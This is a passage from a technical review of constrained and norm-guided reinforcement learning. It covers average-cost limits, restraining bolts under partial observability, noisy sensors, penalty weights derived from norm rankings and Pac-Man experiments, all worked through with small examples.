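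Zhang and colleagues claim consistent reductions in safety violations, but their results in ZonesEnv, where a robot has to visit coloured zones in a certain order, support this only weakly. The robot hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7% under the two versions of their method, compared with 6.0% under an ordinary Lagrangian method and 3.7% under plain PPO without any temporal rule. With three training runs per method and error margins of two to four percentage points, these differences mean little. The wall-hit rate also does not measure how well the robot followed its temporal rules, because breaking those rules generates the costs, while hitting a wall only lowers the reward.

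### What an average permits

In a constrained MDP, the agent gains nothing by keeping expected violations further below the limit. Whenever violations increase reward, the best policy therefore commits as many as the limit allows, as the merchant does when it deliberately takes route A on a quarter of its journeys.

An average also says little about individual episodes. Both of the following policies for the waiter meet a limit of 0.25 surplus drinks per evening:

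| Policy | Average | Chance of any violation | Average in the worst 1% of evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surplus drink in every fourth evening | 0.25 | 25% | 1 |
| 25 surplus drinks in one evening out of 100 | 0.25 | 1% | 25 |

Giving grave breaches a higher cost helps only partly. If serving alcohol to a minor has a cost of 100, a limit of 0.25 per evening still permits it once every 400 evenings on average. The designer no longer has to weigh violations against reward, but still has to weigh them against each other by deciding how many lesser breaches equal one grave breach.

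Averaging is riskier still if the score rewards the agent for keeping a wide safety margin. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that usually satisfies a rule by a large margin but sometimes breaks it can outscore one that always satisfies it by a small margin. For example, if each episode's score is the safety margin, or 0 for a violation, an agent that keeps a margin of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and breaks the rule in the other averages 9, while an agent that always keeps a margin of 5 averages 5.

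Only a policy that solves the constrained problem is guaranteed to keep even the average number of violations within the limit. The merchant broke the rule in each of its first nine rounds, before the penalty had grown large enough, and training with neural networks may never reach a solution. Zhang and colleagues prove only that their method, on average over training, gets near a point where small changes to the policy and the penalty bring no further improvement. The policy at that point may not be the best one, and a policy near it may still exceed the limit.

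### Stricter limits

A designer who cares about individual episodes can replace the limit on average cost with a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. If the chance of any surplus drink in an evening must not exceed 5%, the waiter may not serve one surplus drink every fourth evening, but it may still serve 25 in one evening out of 100. The designer can instead limit conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes. If the average for the worst 1% of evenings must not exceed 2, the policy that serves 25 surplus drinks in one evening fails, and the policy that serves one every fourth evening passes.

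To respect such limits, an agent needs to know how much of its allowance it has already used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and penalises every episode that exceeds the limit. Depending on the form of the penalty, this is equivalent to a limit on a percentile of the cost, on conditional value-at-risk or on the worst case. An infinite penalty rules out every policy with any chance of exceeding the limit. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sootla and colleagues (2022) also use an infinite penalty once the allowance is used up. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty because its mathematical guarantees depend on one.

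The designer can also require that the limit hold at every point of an episode instead of only at the start. In the two-route example, the expected number of violations is 0.25 before the merchant tosses its coin, but rises to 1 once the coin has selected route A. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies this stricter requirement to agents that see only part of the world's state, and proves that at least one optimal policy then does not randomise. Under this requirement, the merchant would have to take route B every time and give up the extra reward of 1.

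If the limit on expected violations is zero, an agent that meets it has zero probability of a violation, because no episode can have a negative number of violations. Wagner and colleagues also prove that the agent doesn't need to randomise in this case.

A Lagrangian method works poorly with a limit of zero, however, because the update rule can then only raise the penalty. The merchant would still learn to take route B, because λ would climb past 4 and stay there. But if an occasional violation is unavoidable, λ grows without bound and the task reward eventually stops mattering. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doesn't apply either, since it requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

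Quint and colleagues therefore enforce limits of zero violations by removing actions. Before the agent acts, their software checks which state the automaton would enter, and if that state is a violation, it tries the agent's next-best action. Across eight combinations of game and rule in three Atari games, this eliminated violations as long as the check stayed on. When the check ran only during training, the resulting agent committed 14.62 violations of the same-direction rule per 100 steps in Space Invaders, more than the 10.88 of an agent trained without the rule.

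The check looks only one step ahead, which was enough in these games because the agent always had a permitted action. In tasks where the agent can run out of permitted actions, the software needs a model of the world, as a shield does.

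## Rules about things the agent cannot see

Under the original restraining bolt, a robot waiter is supposed to keep wine from minors without perceiving guests' ages. How well it can do this depends on how the hidden facts relate to what it perceives. According to the main theorem of the 2019 paper, the current bolt and agent states are always enough for an optimal policy. The published proof doesn't establish this in general, and a small counterexample shows that it can be false.

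### The step that drops the fluents

De Giacomo and colleagues start the proof from the process whose states are triples (q, s, ℓ) of bolt state, agent state and current fluents. The value of such a triple under a policy is

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [ R″ + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′) ]

where a is the action the policy prescribes and the sum runs over all possible next triples. The reward R″ doesn't depend on ℓ. If the probabilities didn't either, the value would be the same for all ℓ, and the agent could ignore the fluents. The proof argues that the next bolt state q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′ without ℓ, and concludes that

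P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The probability on the left has two factors:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′ | q, ℓ′) · P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

The first factor describes the automaton, which doesn't need ℓ. The second describes the world, and the paper defines it as a function of ℓ. Dropping ℓ therefore requires that the next observation and the next fluents be independent of the current hidden fluents, given the agent state, the bolt state and the action. The paper doesn't state this condition.

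Without it, the right-hand side has no fixed meaning, because averaging over the hidden fluents requires knowing how often each combination occurs together with q and s. That frequency can depend on the agent's policy.

The gap is already present in Lemma 5, which restricts the agent to policies without memory on the claim that this loses nothing. An MDP is guaranteed to have an optimal policy without memory only if the agent sees the whole state, which here includes ℓ. An agent that sees only q and s faces a partially observable MDP, where the best policy may need the history.

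Adding fluents until the world's transition function exists, as the paper suggests, doesn't solve the problem. It makes the paper's stated assumption easier to satisfy, but it can break its unstated assumption because the agent can't see the added fluents.

This criticism comes from an analysis of the published proof and has not been reported in the literature. De Giacomo and colleagues restate in 2020 that policies without memory don't prevent an optimal solution, and refer to the 2019 proof. Varricchione and colleagues also repeat the result without qualification in their 2023 workshop paper, and neither paper supplies the missing condition.

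The pair (q, s) also behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP under a somewhat weaker condition, that the next agent state and the next bolt state are independent of the current hidden fluents. For example, Anna's shirt has the same colour all evening, so the next fluents depend on the current ones. This doesn't matter as long as no formula mentions shirts and nothing the robot perceives depends on them.

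### A light that the agent cannot see

Suppose an agent can press a button or wait, and perceives nothing, so S has a single state. A hidden light starts green and switches between green and red after every step. An episode lasts four steps, and each press earns 1. The bolt uses two fluents, c ("the light is red") and h ("the agent has just pressed on red"). Its only formula, ◇(*Last* ∧ h), has a reward of −3, so a press on red earns 1 − 3 = −2. The bolt state is *Red press* right after such a press and *Clear* otherwise.

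An agent without memory has to choose one action for each bolt state:

| Policy | Green | Red | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in *Clear* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press in both bolt states | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Press in *Clear*, wait in *Red press* | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Count steps, press on odd ones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy without memory earns 0, while the policy that counts steps earns 2. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of pressing in *Clear* brings the expected total below 0. The 2019 paper's problem definition allows the counting policy, since the number of steps so far is the length of the history of bolt states and agent states.

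The disputed equation fails here as soon as the agent presses in *Clear*. The next bolt state is then always *Clear* if the light is green and *Red press* if it is red. The automaton's move depends only on h, but h depends on the colour of the light one step earlier. The averages also depend on the policy. Half of the agent's steps in *Clear* fall on red if it always waits, and two thirds do if it always presses.

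The four-step limit does not cause this problem, although short episodes can make counting useful even in an ordinary MDP. If the light alternates forever and γ is 0.9, pressing on every green earns a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. An agent limited to one fixed action per bolt state still can't do better than waiting forever and earning 0.

In this version, the agent without memory loses reward but obeys the rule. With a smaller penalty, it breaks the rule as well. Suppose the penalty for pressing on red is 1.5 instead of 3, so each such press earns a net −0.5. The agent that counts steps still waits on red and earns 2. The agent without memory now does best by pressing every time, which earns 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1 and breaks the rule twice. Any penalty between 1 and 2 is large enough to make the agent with memory obey, but too small to make the agent without memory obey.

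### Where the bolt state is enough

The theorem is safe to rely on when something the agent can see determines the hidden fact. In De Giacomo and colleagues' party test, everyone sits in a known place, so the robot's position at a table determines which guest it is serving and that guest's age. If serving wine at Anna's window table always reduces its reward, the robot learns to bring lemonade there without any notion of age. But because it has only learned about the table, the trained robot may bring Anna wine if she sits somewhere else at the next party.

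Neufeld and colleagues derive every fluent from the agent's own state. This avoids the gap in the proof, but it means their rules can't be about things the agent does not see.

Other hidden facts, such as whether Anna has had a drink, are safe because the bolt state records them. The bolt state can also reveal facts it was not designed to record. Suppose Anna, who is sixteen, and Ben, an adult, sit at separate tables, chosen at random each evening, and stay there. The robot always begins by taking a lemonade to the left table. The bolt state then changes to "Anna served" or "Ben served", which shows who is sitting at the right table. If it is Ben, the robot can bring him wine. It has broken no rule and needs no memory beyond the bolt state.

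This example violates the independence condition at the first delivery, because the next bolt state depends on who is sitting on the left. The condition is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

The hidden light belongs to neither group, since nothing the agent perceives reveals its colour and the bolt state doesn't record it. One of De Giacomo and colleagues' tests has the same problem. Their Breakout agents perceive the paddle and the ball's position and direction, but not the bricks. Whether the ball bounces next depends on whether a brick is in its way. The bolt's rule is to clear the columns from left to right, so its automaton has to record how many columns are gone, but not which bricks remain in the others.

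Both Breakout agents still learned to clear the columns in order. Breaking the condition therefore removes the guarantee of optimality, but an agent can still learn a good policy. De Giacomo and colleagues say they chose training times long enough to find a policy consistent with the rule, "although in general not optimal". Their learning algorithm, n-step Sarsa with n = 100, may also have helped. It adds up the rewards of the next hundred steps before relying on an estimate for a later state, so misleading states affect it less than they affect Q-learning, which relies on an estimate after every step.

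### Giving the agent a memory

For the alternating light, a step counter is memory enough. In general, the agent needs a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden situation given everything it has observed so far. Suppose the light changes colour with a probability of 10% at each step instead of alternating. If the agent knows that the light was green k steps ago and has learned nothing since, the probability that it is green now is

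0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ

With the original penalty of 3, pressing is worthwhile if this probability exceeds two thirds. It is 90% after one step and about 66% after five, so by the fifth step the agent should stop relying on what it knew.

Designers can compute such beliefs only if they know how the hidden facts change. Otherwise, they can use a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary of the past from each step to the next, or learn an automaton that tracks the past. The automaton suits regular decision processes, where the effects of an action depend on the past only through the state of some finite automaton. The alternating light is an example, because the agent only needs to track whether the step is odd or even, which takes two states. A finite automaton can only approximate the belief about the randomly changing light, which can take infinitely many values, so that world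 is not a regular decision process.

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) follows this approach for partially observable tasks. A reward machine is a finite automaton whose transitions carry rewards, so its state tracks progress through a task much as a bolt state does. The agent learns the machine from experience instead of receiving it from a designer. The method uses discrete optimisation to look for a machine that divides the task into subtasks whose best memoryless policies are together optimal for the whole task. On three partially observable tasks, it did significantly better than A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard deep-learning algorithms.

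Such a machine would supply what the agent lacks in the light example, but it can't supply information that the history doesn't contain. If the light's colour were chosen independently at random at every step, no memory would help, and the agent would do best never to press.

Memory can also increase the number of violations. Suppose a guest is a minor on half of all evenings, the robot makes ten deliveries to that guest, and each wine earns 2 and each lemonade 1. There is no limit on drinks, but the bolt subtracts 5 for every glass of wine served to a minor and then resets its automaton, so the bolt state keeps no trace of the offence. For a robot without memory, a wine is worth 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so it serves ten lemonades, earns 10 and never breaks the rule. A robot that remembers its penalties can serve one wine as a test:

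- If the guest is an adult, no penalty follows. The robot continues with wine and earns 20.
- If the guest is a minor, it earns 2 − 5 = −3 for the first glass and 9 for nine lemonades, or 6 in total.

The average is 13, so an agent with memory does best by deliberately risking a violation every evening, and it commits one every second evening. The test is worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds 11. Memory brings the agent closer to the highest sum of rewards, but the authority might have preferred the more cautious robot.

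### Telling the agent more

The bolt can also give the agent more information. Its definition allows a formula with a reward of zero, which doesn't change the agent's rewards but adds an automaton to the bolt state. In the light example, the authority could add the pair (◇(*Last* ∧ c), 0), whose automaton shows whether the light is red. The agent can then get a reward of 2 without any memory of its own, and the number of bolt states only doubles.

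Varricchione and colleagues likewise give the agent the fluents in their theorem about action masks, but the proof also requires that every fact that helps predict the next step appear somewhere in the mask. It would not cover an environment with a light that affects later events but appears in no formula.

Both solutions lose some of the bolt's advantages. If the extra automaton reports each guest's age, the agent can see data that an authority may want to keep private. Someone must also know how the bolt's fluents affect what the agent perceives and what happens next in order to decide which facts to report. This knowledge is much of the "glue" between the two descriptions that the bolt was designed to avoid.

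### When the sensors are wrong

So far, the bolt has always registered its fluents correctly. A camera that estimates age and recognises faces will sometimes make mistakes, and a single mistake can put an automaton in the wrong state. Suppose the software has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly detecting that Anna is receiving a drink. Over an evening of 100 steps, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A false detection moves her automaton from *None* to *One*, and her first real drink then moves it to *Too many*, where it stays.

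Research on reward machines has examined this problem more closely than research on bolts. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found in vision-based experiments that agents using naive methods tend to exploit errors in their own model of the fluents, which leads to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. For example, a robot waiter might learn to serve wine in a dark corner where everyone looks like an adult on camera.

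The remedy in the same paper is to estimate the state of the reward machine directly instead of estimating each fluent separately. This helps because errors in the separate estimates are often related. Suppose a guest has a 30% chance of being a minor, based on the camera image, and the robot serves that guest ten glasses of wine. Treating the ten readings as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, that the robot has served a minor. But the guest is the same each time, so the probability is still 30%. A direct estimate of whether the automaton is in *Broken* can account for this.

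*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) extends the idea to partially observable worlds in general and treats the whole task as a partially observable MDP. Its algorithms use the structure of the reward machine to learn faster and earn more reward when the fluents are uncertain.

Both of these methods start from a known machine. Learning the machine is harder, because every false detection can put a step into it that the task doesn't have. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, handle this with a method called Prob-IRM:

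1. From the sensor readings, the method computes the probability that each event really occurred. If 20% of guests are minors, and the camera flags 95% of minors and 10% of adults, a flagged guest is a minor with a probability of 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%.
2. A logic-based learning program looks for a machine that explains the recorded episodes. It weighs the length of the machine against a penalty for each episode left unexplained, so it can leave a doubtful episode unexplained instead of adding a complication to fit it.
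3. The agent learns a policy using a belief over the machine's states, which also determines extra rewards for progress.
4. When an episode probably contradicts the current machine, the program learns a new one.

Parac and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than a recurrent version of PPO, at several noise levels. Its advantage over the recurrent network suggests that an explicit automaton is useful memory when the task has a clear sequence of stages.

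These results only partly apply to restraining bolts. In Parac and colleagues' setting, the task reward depends on what really happened, and the noise affects only what the agent knows about its progress. A bolt computes its rewards from its own sensors, so a wrong detection produces a wrong reward. If the camera misses one minor in five at random, a penalty of 5 has the average effect of a penalty of 4, and the designer can raise it to compensate. If the camera always misses minors in the dark corner, raising the penalty doesn't help, because it is never applied there. Training in a simulator with perfect virtual sensors keeps the rewards correct, but the robot still has to act on faulty bolt states afterwards.

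### Shields and hidden facts

A shield or action mask can enforce a rule about something the agent cannot observe, provided the shield or mask can observe it. If a mask observes the light and forbids pressing on red, an agent that presses whenever the mask allows it earns 2 without memory and without breaking the rule, because it can infer all it needs from the permitted actions. An agent under a post-posed shield can press every time, and the shield replaces the presses on red with waiting.

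The difficulty returns when the shield cannot observe the fact either. To guarantee safety, the shield must then track every situation compatible with its observations and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. If the light is known to start green and alternate, the shield can work out the colour by counting steps. But if the light changes at random, both colours soon become possible at every step, and the shield has to forbid pressing altogether. At the party, a shield without face recognition would have to ban wine from every table where Anna might be sitting.

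Varricchione and colleagues point out that partial observability for the agent makes no difference as long as the mask's own fluents are fully observable. They leave the case where those fluents are not fully observable to future work, and suggest building on methods for evaluating temporal formulas on incomplete traces.

### Guests who change seats

The party robot could show how much the independence condition matters in practice. The experiment would keep De Giacomo and colleagues' rule and let Anna and Ben change seats without the robot noticing. Three agents would train under the same bolt: one with only the bolt state, one with an added memory, and one that also sees who is sitting where. The analysis above predicts the following:

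| Seating | Bolt state only | With memory | With guests' identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | as good as the others | as good as the others | best possible |
| Guests swap on a fixed schedule | worse | close to the best | best possible |
| Guests swap at random moments | worse | better at most in part | best possible |

The guests must swap before the robot has time to serve both, or it could finish before the swap. The robot's walking time must also vary, for instance because people sometimes block its way. Otherwise, an agent without memory could work out how much time had passed from its position and the bolt state, and follow the schedule after all. The experimenters should count deliveries and violations separately, because a robot that stops serving once it is unsure who is who never brings anyone a second drink, but may leave Ben without a first one.

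If the agent with only the bolt state kept up under the fixed schedule, the gap in the proof would matter less for robots like this one than the hidden light example suggests. If it fell behind and adding memory made up the difference, designers would have a reason to add memory before increasing the penalty. Under random swaps, neither memory nor a larger penalty would replace a sensor that recognises the guests.

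## How large the penalty must be

An agent that can tell when it is about to break a rule may still break it, because a penalty only lowers the reward for doing so. Whether a penalty can effectively prohibit violations depends on its size, and on whether anyone can find the right size.

### Breaking even

Suppose the waiter earns 4 more by breaking a rule than by obeying it. If the violation is certain, the penalty weight must be above 4. If the shortcut leads to a violation only one time in ten, the waiter expects to pay only a tenth of the penalty, so the weight must be above 40. In general, if breaking the rule brings an extra reward g and an extra probability p of a violation, the agent obeys when the weight r satisfies

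r > g / p

Careful behaviour can also lead to violations, so p is the difference between the risks of careless and careful behaviour. If a waiter spills a drink on 2% of its trips when it walks and 3% when it hurries, and hurrying earns 4 more reward, the weight must exceed 4 / 0.01 = 400. Delay increases the required weight further. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the gain counts for only about 35% of its size, so even when a violation is certain, a gain of 4 requires a weight of about 11.5.

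The weight must pass this test against every other policy the agent could follow. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so some finite weight is large enough. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) relies on a result of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. If some policy minimises violations from every state, there is a weight at which every optimal policy also does so and earns the most task reward that any such policy can.

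Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues against penalties altogether, because an agent with unbounded rewards might always find one high enough to justify a violation. This objection fails in a finite, discounted MDP, where rewards are bounded, but a designer who doesn't know the bound still can't be sure that a given penalty is large enough.

### A compromise that no penalty selects

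A penalty can also fail because no size is right. In the earlier example of the merchant with two routes, route A earns 10 with one violation and route B earns 6 with none. Suppose there is also a route C, which crosses the dangerous area only when the river is high. It earns 7.5 and involves half a violation on average. An authority might consider it a fair compromise, but no penalty leads the merchant to choose it:

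| Route | Reward | Violations | Value at penalty 3 | at 4 | at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Route C is at least as good as A only if the penalty is 5 or more, and at least as good as B only if it is 3 or less.

On a graph of reward against violations, the straight line from B to A passes through a reward of 8 at half a violation, and C lies below it. Choosing a penalty is like choosing the slope of a line, then lowering the line until it touches a point. The line can touch the corners of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, but never a point inside a dent, such as C. The survey *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes this as the general weakness of weighted sums, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows it for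 an agent that must always make the same choice.

The dent disappears if the agent may randomise. A merchant that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B also commits half a violation on average, and it earns 8. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the achievable results in a discounted MDP then form a shape without dents, so each of the best trade-offs is optimal under some set of weights. But as with the earlier mixture of A and B, no penalty makes the coin toss the only optimal policy.

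Adjusting the penalty to find a compromise can therefore waste effort, because all values on the same side of 4 give the same route. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale, where many weights led to solutions that earlier weights had already produced.

Other ways of combining the two quantities can reach route C. The Chebyshev method measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 reward and no violations, and each missing unit of reward counts as 1 and each violation as 5, the largest shortfall is 5 for A, 4 for B and 2.5 for C, so the method picks C. But the largest of several totals is not a sum of per-step rewards, so a bolt cannot express it as an extra reward, and ordinary Q-learning does not apply. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*,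 the Chebyshev method beat the weighted sum in one experiment and lost to it in another.

### Computing weights from a ranking

A strict ranking of norms never requires a compromise like route C, so penalties can enforce it. The ordered normative restraining bolts of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) use this property. The designer supplies the violation formulas and a ranking, but no numbers. The goal is a "prioritised compliance policy", which has the fewest expected discounted violations of the top norm from every state. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on, with the task reward considered last.

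Unlike a maximally compliant policy, such a policy always exists, even when norms conflict, because each round keeps the best of the policies left by the previous round.

Software then turns the ranking into penalty weights in three steps:

1. **Find the candidates.** Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and improves it by repeatedly looking one step ahead. Convex hull value iteration, an algorithm by Barrett and Narayanan, stores a set of vectors for each state. A vector has one entry for the violations of each norm and one for the task reward. After each update, the algorithm discards vectors that are not the best for any choice of weights. From the merchant's three routes, it would keep (−1, 10) and (0, 6) and discard (−0.5, 7.5).
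2. **Apply the ranking.** From the remaining vectors, the software picks the one that the ranking puts first. Here that is (0, 6), route B.
3. **Find the smallest weights that make it win.** This is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a weighted sum under conditions that are also weighted sums.

With V* for the chosen vector and w for the list of weights (r₁, …, rₙ, 1), the linear program is

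minimise r₁ + … + rₙ subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other candidate V, and every rᵢ > 0

The small number ε prevents ties. For the two routes, the condition is 6 ≥ 10 − r + ε, so r is 4 + ε. The program does this break-even calculation for all candidates at once.

According to the theorem of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, every policy optimal under these weights is a prioritised compliance policy. The agent can therefore train with ordinary Q-learning and a weighted sum, and the policy it learns still follows the ranking.

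The theorem covers every state, but the implementation imposes the conditions only at the merchant's starting point to keep the linear program small. The ranking then holds for journeys that begin there. If the merchant started somewhere else, where a violation earns more, the same weights might be too small.

### The merchant's weights

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan computed weights for the merchant under three sets of norms:

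| Norms | Computed weights |
|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first) | 15.5 |
| Stay out of danger (ranked second) | 57.5 |
| Stay out of danger | 2.9 |
| If attacked in a dangerous area, hand over the goods | 67.7 |
| Do not extract wood | 88.1 |
| Permission to extract wood when carrying none | −88.1 (cancels the penalty) |

Under the ranked pair, the merchant crosses the one dangerous area it cannot avoid, skips the richer route through the other dangerous area, and arrives before sunset.

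In the second set, where the merchant again has to keep moving towards the market, the order of the norms makes no difference. The weights the group picked by hand in 2024, 5 and 120, were each between 1.7 and 1.8 times the computed minimum.

In the third set, the permission takes effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passes the first tree, extracts wood from the second and then obeys the ban again. It can adapt without retraining because it has learned a separate Q-function for each norm, so the software can leave one out of the sum and add it back later. Some such changes require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the much slower first step. The stored Q-functions estimate what follows if the merchant keeps to its old policy, so the behaviour they produce under changed norms may not be the best available.

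The duty to stay out of danger needs a weight of 57.5 in one set of norms but only 2.9 in another, probably because in the second set the merchant must either give up its goods in a dangerous area or incur a further penalty of 67.7, so going there brings little reward. The weight a norm needs therefore depends on the map, the task and the other norms in force.

### Why a lower-ranked norm can need the larger weight

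In the first set, the norm that matters less has nearly four times the weight of the one that matters more. A ranking settles which norm gives way in a conflict, whereas a weight has to offset whatever the agent would gain from a violation. A simplified version of the merchant's choice, without discounting, shows how these come apart:

| Plan | Task reward | Deadline missed | Dangerous areas entered |
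|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct route | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Rich route | 100 | 0 | 2 |

If the deadline ranks first, the right plan is the direct route. The direct route beats the rich route only if the danger weight exceeds 50, and it beats staying at home only if the deadline weight exceeds the danger weight minus 50. With ε = 1, the linear program gives 51 for danger and 2 for the deadline. The deadline weight can be small because the task already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market, but the danger weight must be large enough to outweigh the extra goods.

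A designer who doubts that a penalty of 51 is enough might raise it to 60 and leave the penalty for missing the deadline at 2. The direct route is then worth 50 − 60 = −10 and staying at home is worth −2, so the merchant stays at home and misses the deadline, which is the higher-ranked norm. When norms conflict, raising the penalty for one can cause more violations of another.

### What the computation costs

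For the ranked pair, the computation took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and used up to 256 GB of memory. The other cases ran on a computer with 16 GB. All the cases involve one merchant on one small map.

The amount of computation depends on the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of product states. The waiter has four actions and 12 product states, so there can be 4¹², or almost 17 million, candidates. Most of them are not the best for any weights, and the software can ignore states that the agent never reaches, but each extra norm multiplies the number of states. Standard value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning agent often doesn't have.

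### The car that stays in the garage

Strict ranking has a deeper problem, which Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) illustrate with a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The probability of a collision is zero in the garage and slightly more than zero on any road, so a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage whatever its passengers tell it to do. Under the break-even formula, if a trip is worth 10 and carries a one-in-a-million risk of collision, any weight above ten million has the same effect.

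They respond by softening the ranking and searching for weights instead of deriving them. A designer gives each norm i a rank k(i), where higher numbers mean higher priority and two norms may share a rank. A policy then gets the score

expected return / highest possible return + Σ bᵏ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (1 − expected violations of i / most possible violations of i)

The base b determines how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, the value the paper uses, cutting a norm's violation rate by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the rate of a norm one rank lower by ten points. If b is large enough, the score reproduces the strict ranking. As b approaches 1, all norms and the task count about equally.

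To find the weights, an optimisation program chooses a set of penalties, a learning algorithm trains agents with them, and the software scores the agents' behaviour. The program then uses the scores so far to choose the next set.

This score is a weighted sum, so it already implies a penalty for each norm, apart from the effect of discounting. An agent that could learn the exact optimum would not need the search. But a neural network with limited training may do better with different penalties, which the search can find. The score also cannot rank a compromise such as route C above both of its neighbours.

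### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested this approach in a version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two randomly moving ghosts and two power pellets, which make the ghosts edible for a while. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost it eats and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The highest possible score is 1,795. They combined four norms:

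- *Vegan* forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. *Vegetarian* is the vegan norm with this permission, so only the orange ghost is off limits.
- *Hungry* requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty* requires it to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

Pac-Man cannot obey both hungry and vegan. Hungry ranks higher, so the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. It can obey both hungry and vegetarian if it eats the blue ghost first.

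They used two deep-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The agents received 83 features of the game and the states of the automata. For each of the six norm sets, the search ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000. In each trial, it trained five agents and tested each for 1,000 games. The final results, shown per game, are averages over 20 newly trained agents with 10,000 games each:

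| Norm set | Algorithm | Hungry violations | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.71 (1.85 orange) | 84.2 | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.64 (1.82 orange) | 85.2 | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1 | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2 | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9 | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7 | 963 |
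| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4 | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2 | 1,441 |
| Hungry + vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1 | 44 |
| Hungry + vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7 | 909 |
| Hungry + vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4 | 1,223 |
| Hungry + vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4 | 1,194 |
| Hungry + vegan + penalty | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4 | 856 |
| Hungry + vegan + penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0 | 1,030 |

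With the vegan norm alone, a penalty works almost as well as a prohibition. Violations fall by more than 99%. The score drops by over 600 points, mainly because Pac-Man eats nearly four fewer ghosts per game, each worth 200 points. During the search, violations and score both fell as the penalty rose, and then levelled off.

The search produced a penalty of 1,637 per ghost eaten. A little over 200 should be enough to stop Pac-Man from hunting ghosts for their points, but Pac-Man can also run into an edible ghost by accident. A penalty of 1,637 makes it worth giving up as many as 163 points to avoid a 10% risk of such an accident.

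Under the conflicting norms, PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game. It ate more than one in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate one after missing the deadline. When the search raised the vegan penalty too far, hungry violations tended to increase, as expected from the merchant's example.

DQN failed under the same norms. It won 18% of its games, scored 44 points on average and missed the deadline in 41% of games. The 41% figure understates how badly it did, because the deadline arrives only when the score reaches 100, and many games ended without reaching it. Pac-Man ate a ghost in at most 9% of games, so about half of the games must have ended this way, with neither a ghost eaten nor a deadline missed.

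The conflict may explain only part of this failure. DQN trained with penalties that had been chosen for this norm set in a search using PPO. It had also done much worse than PPO in preliminary tests with hand-picked penalties. With the *penalty* norm added, however, DQN missed the deadline in only 12% of games, even though the weights again came from a search with PPO. The right weights thus seem to depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the game.

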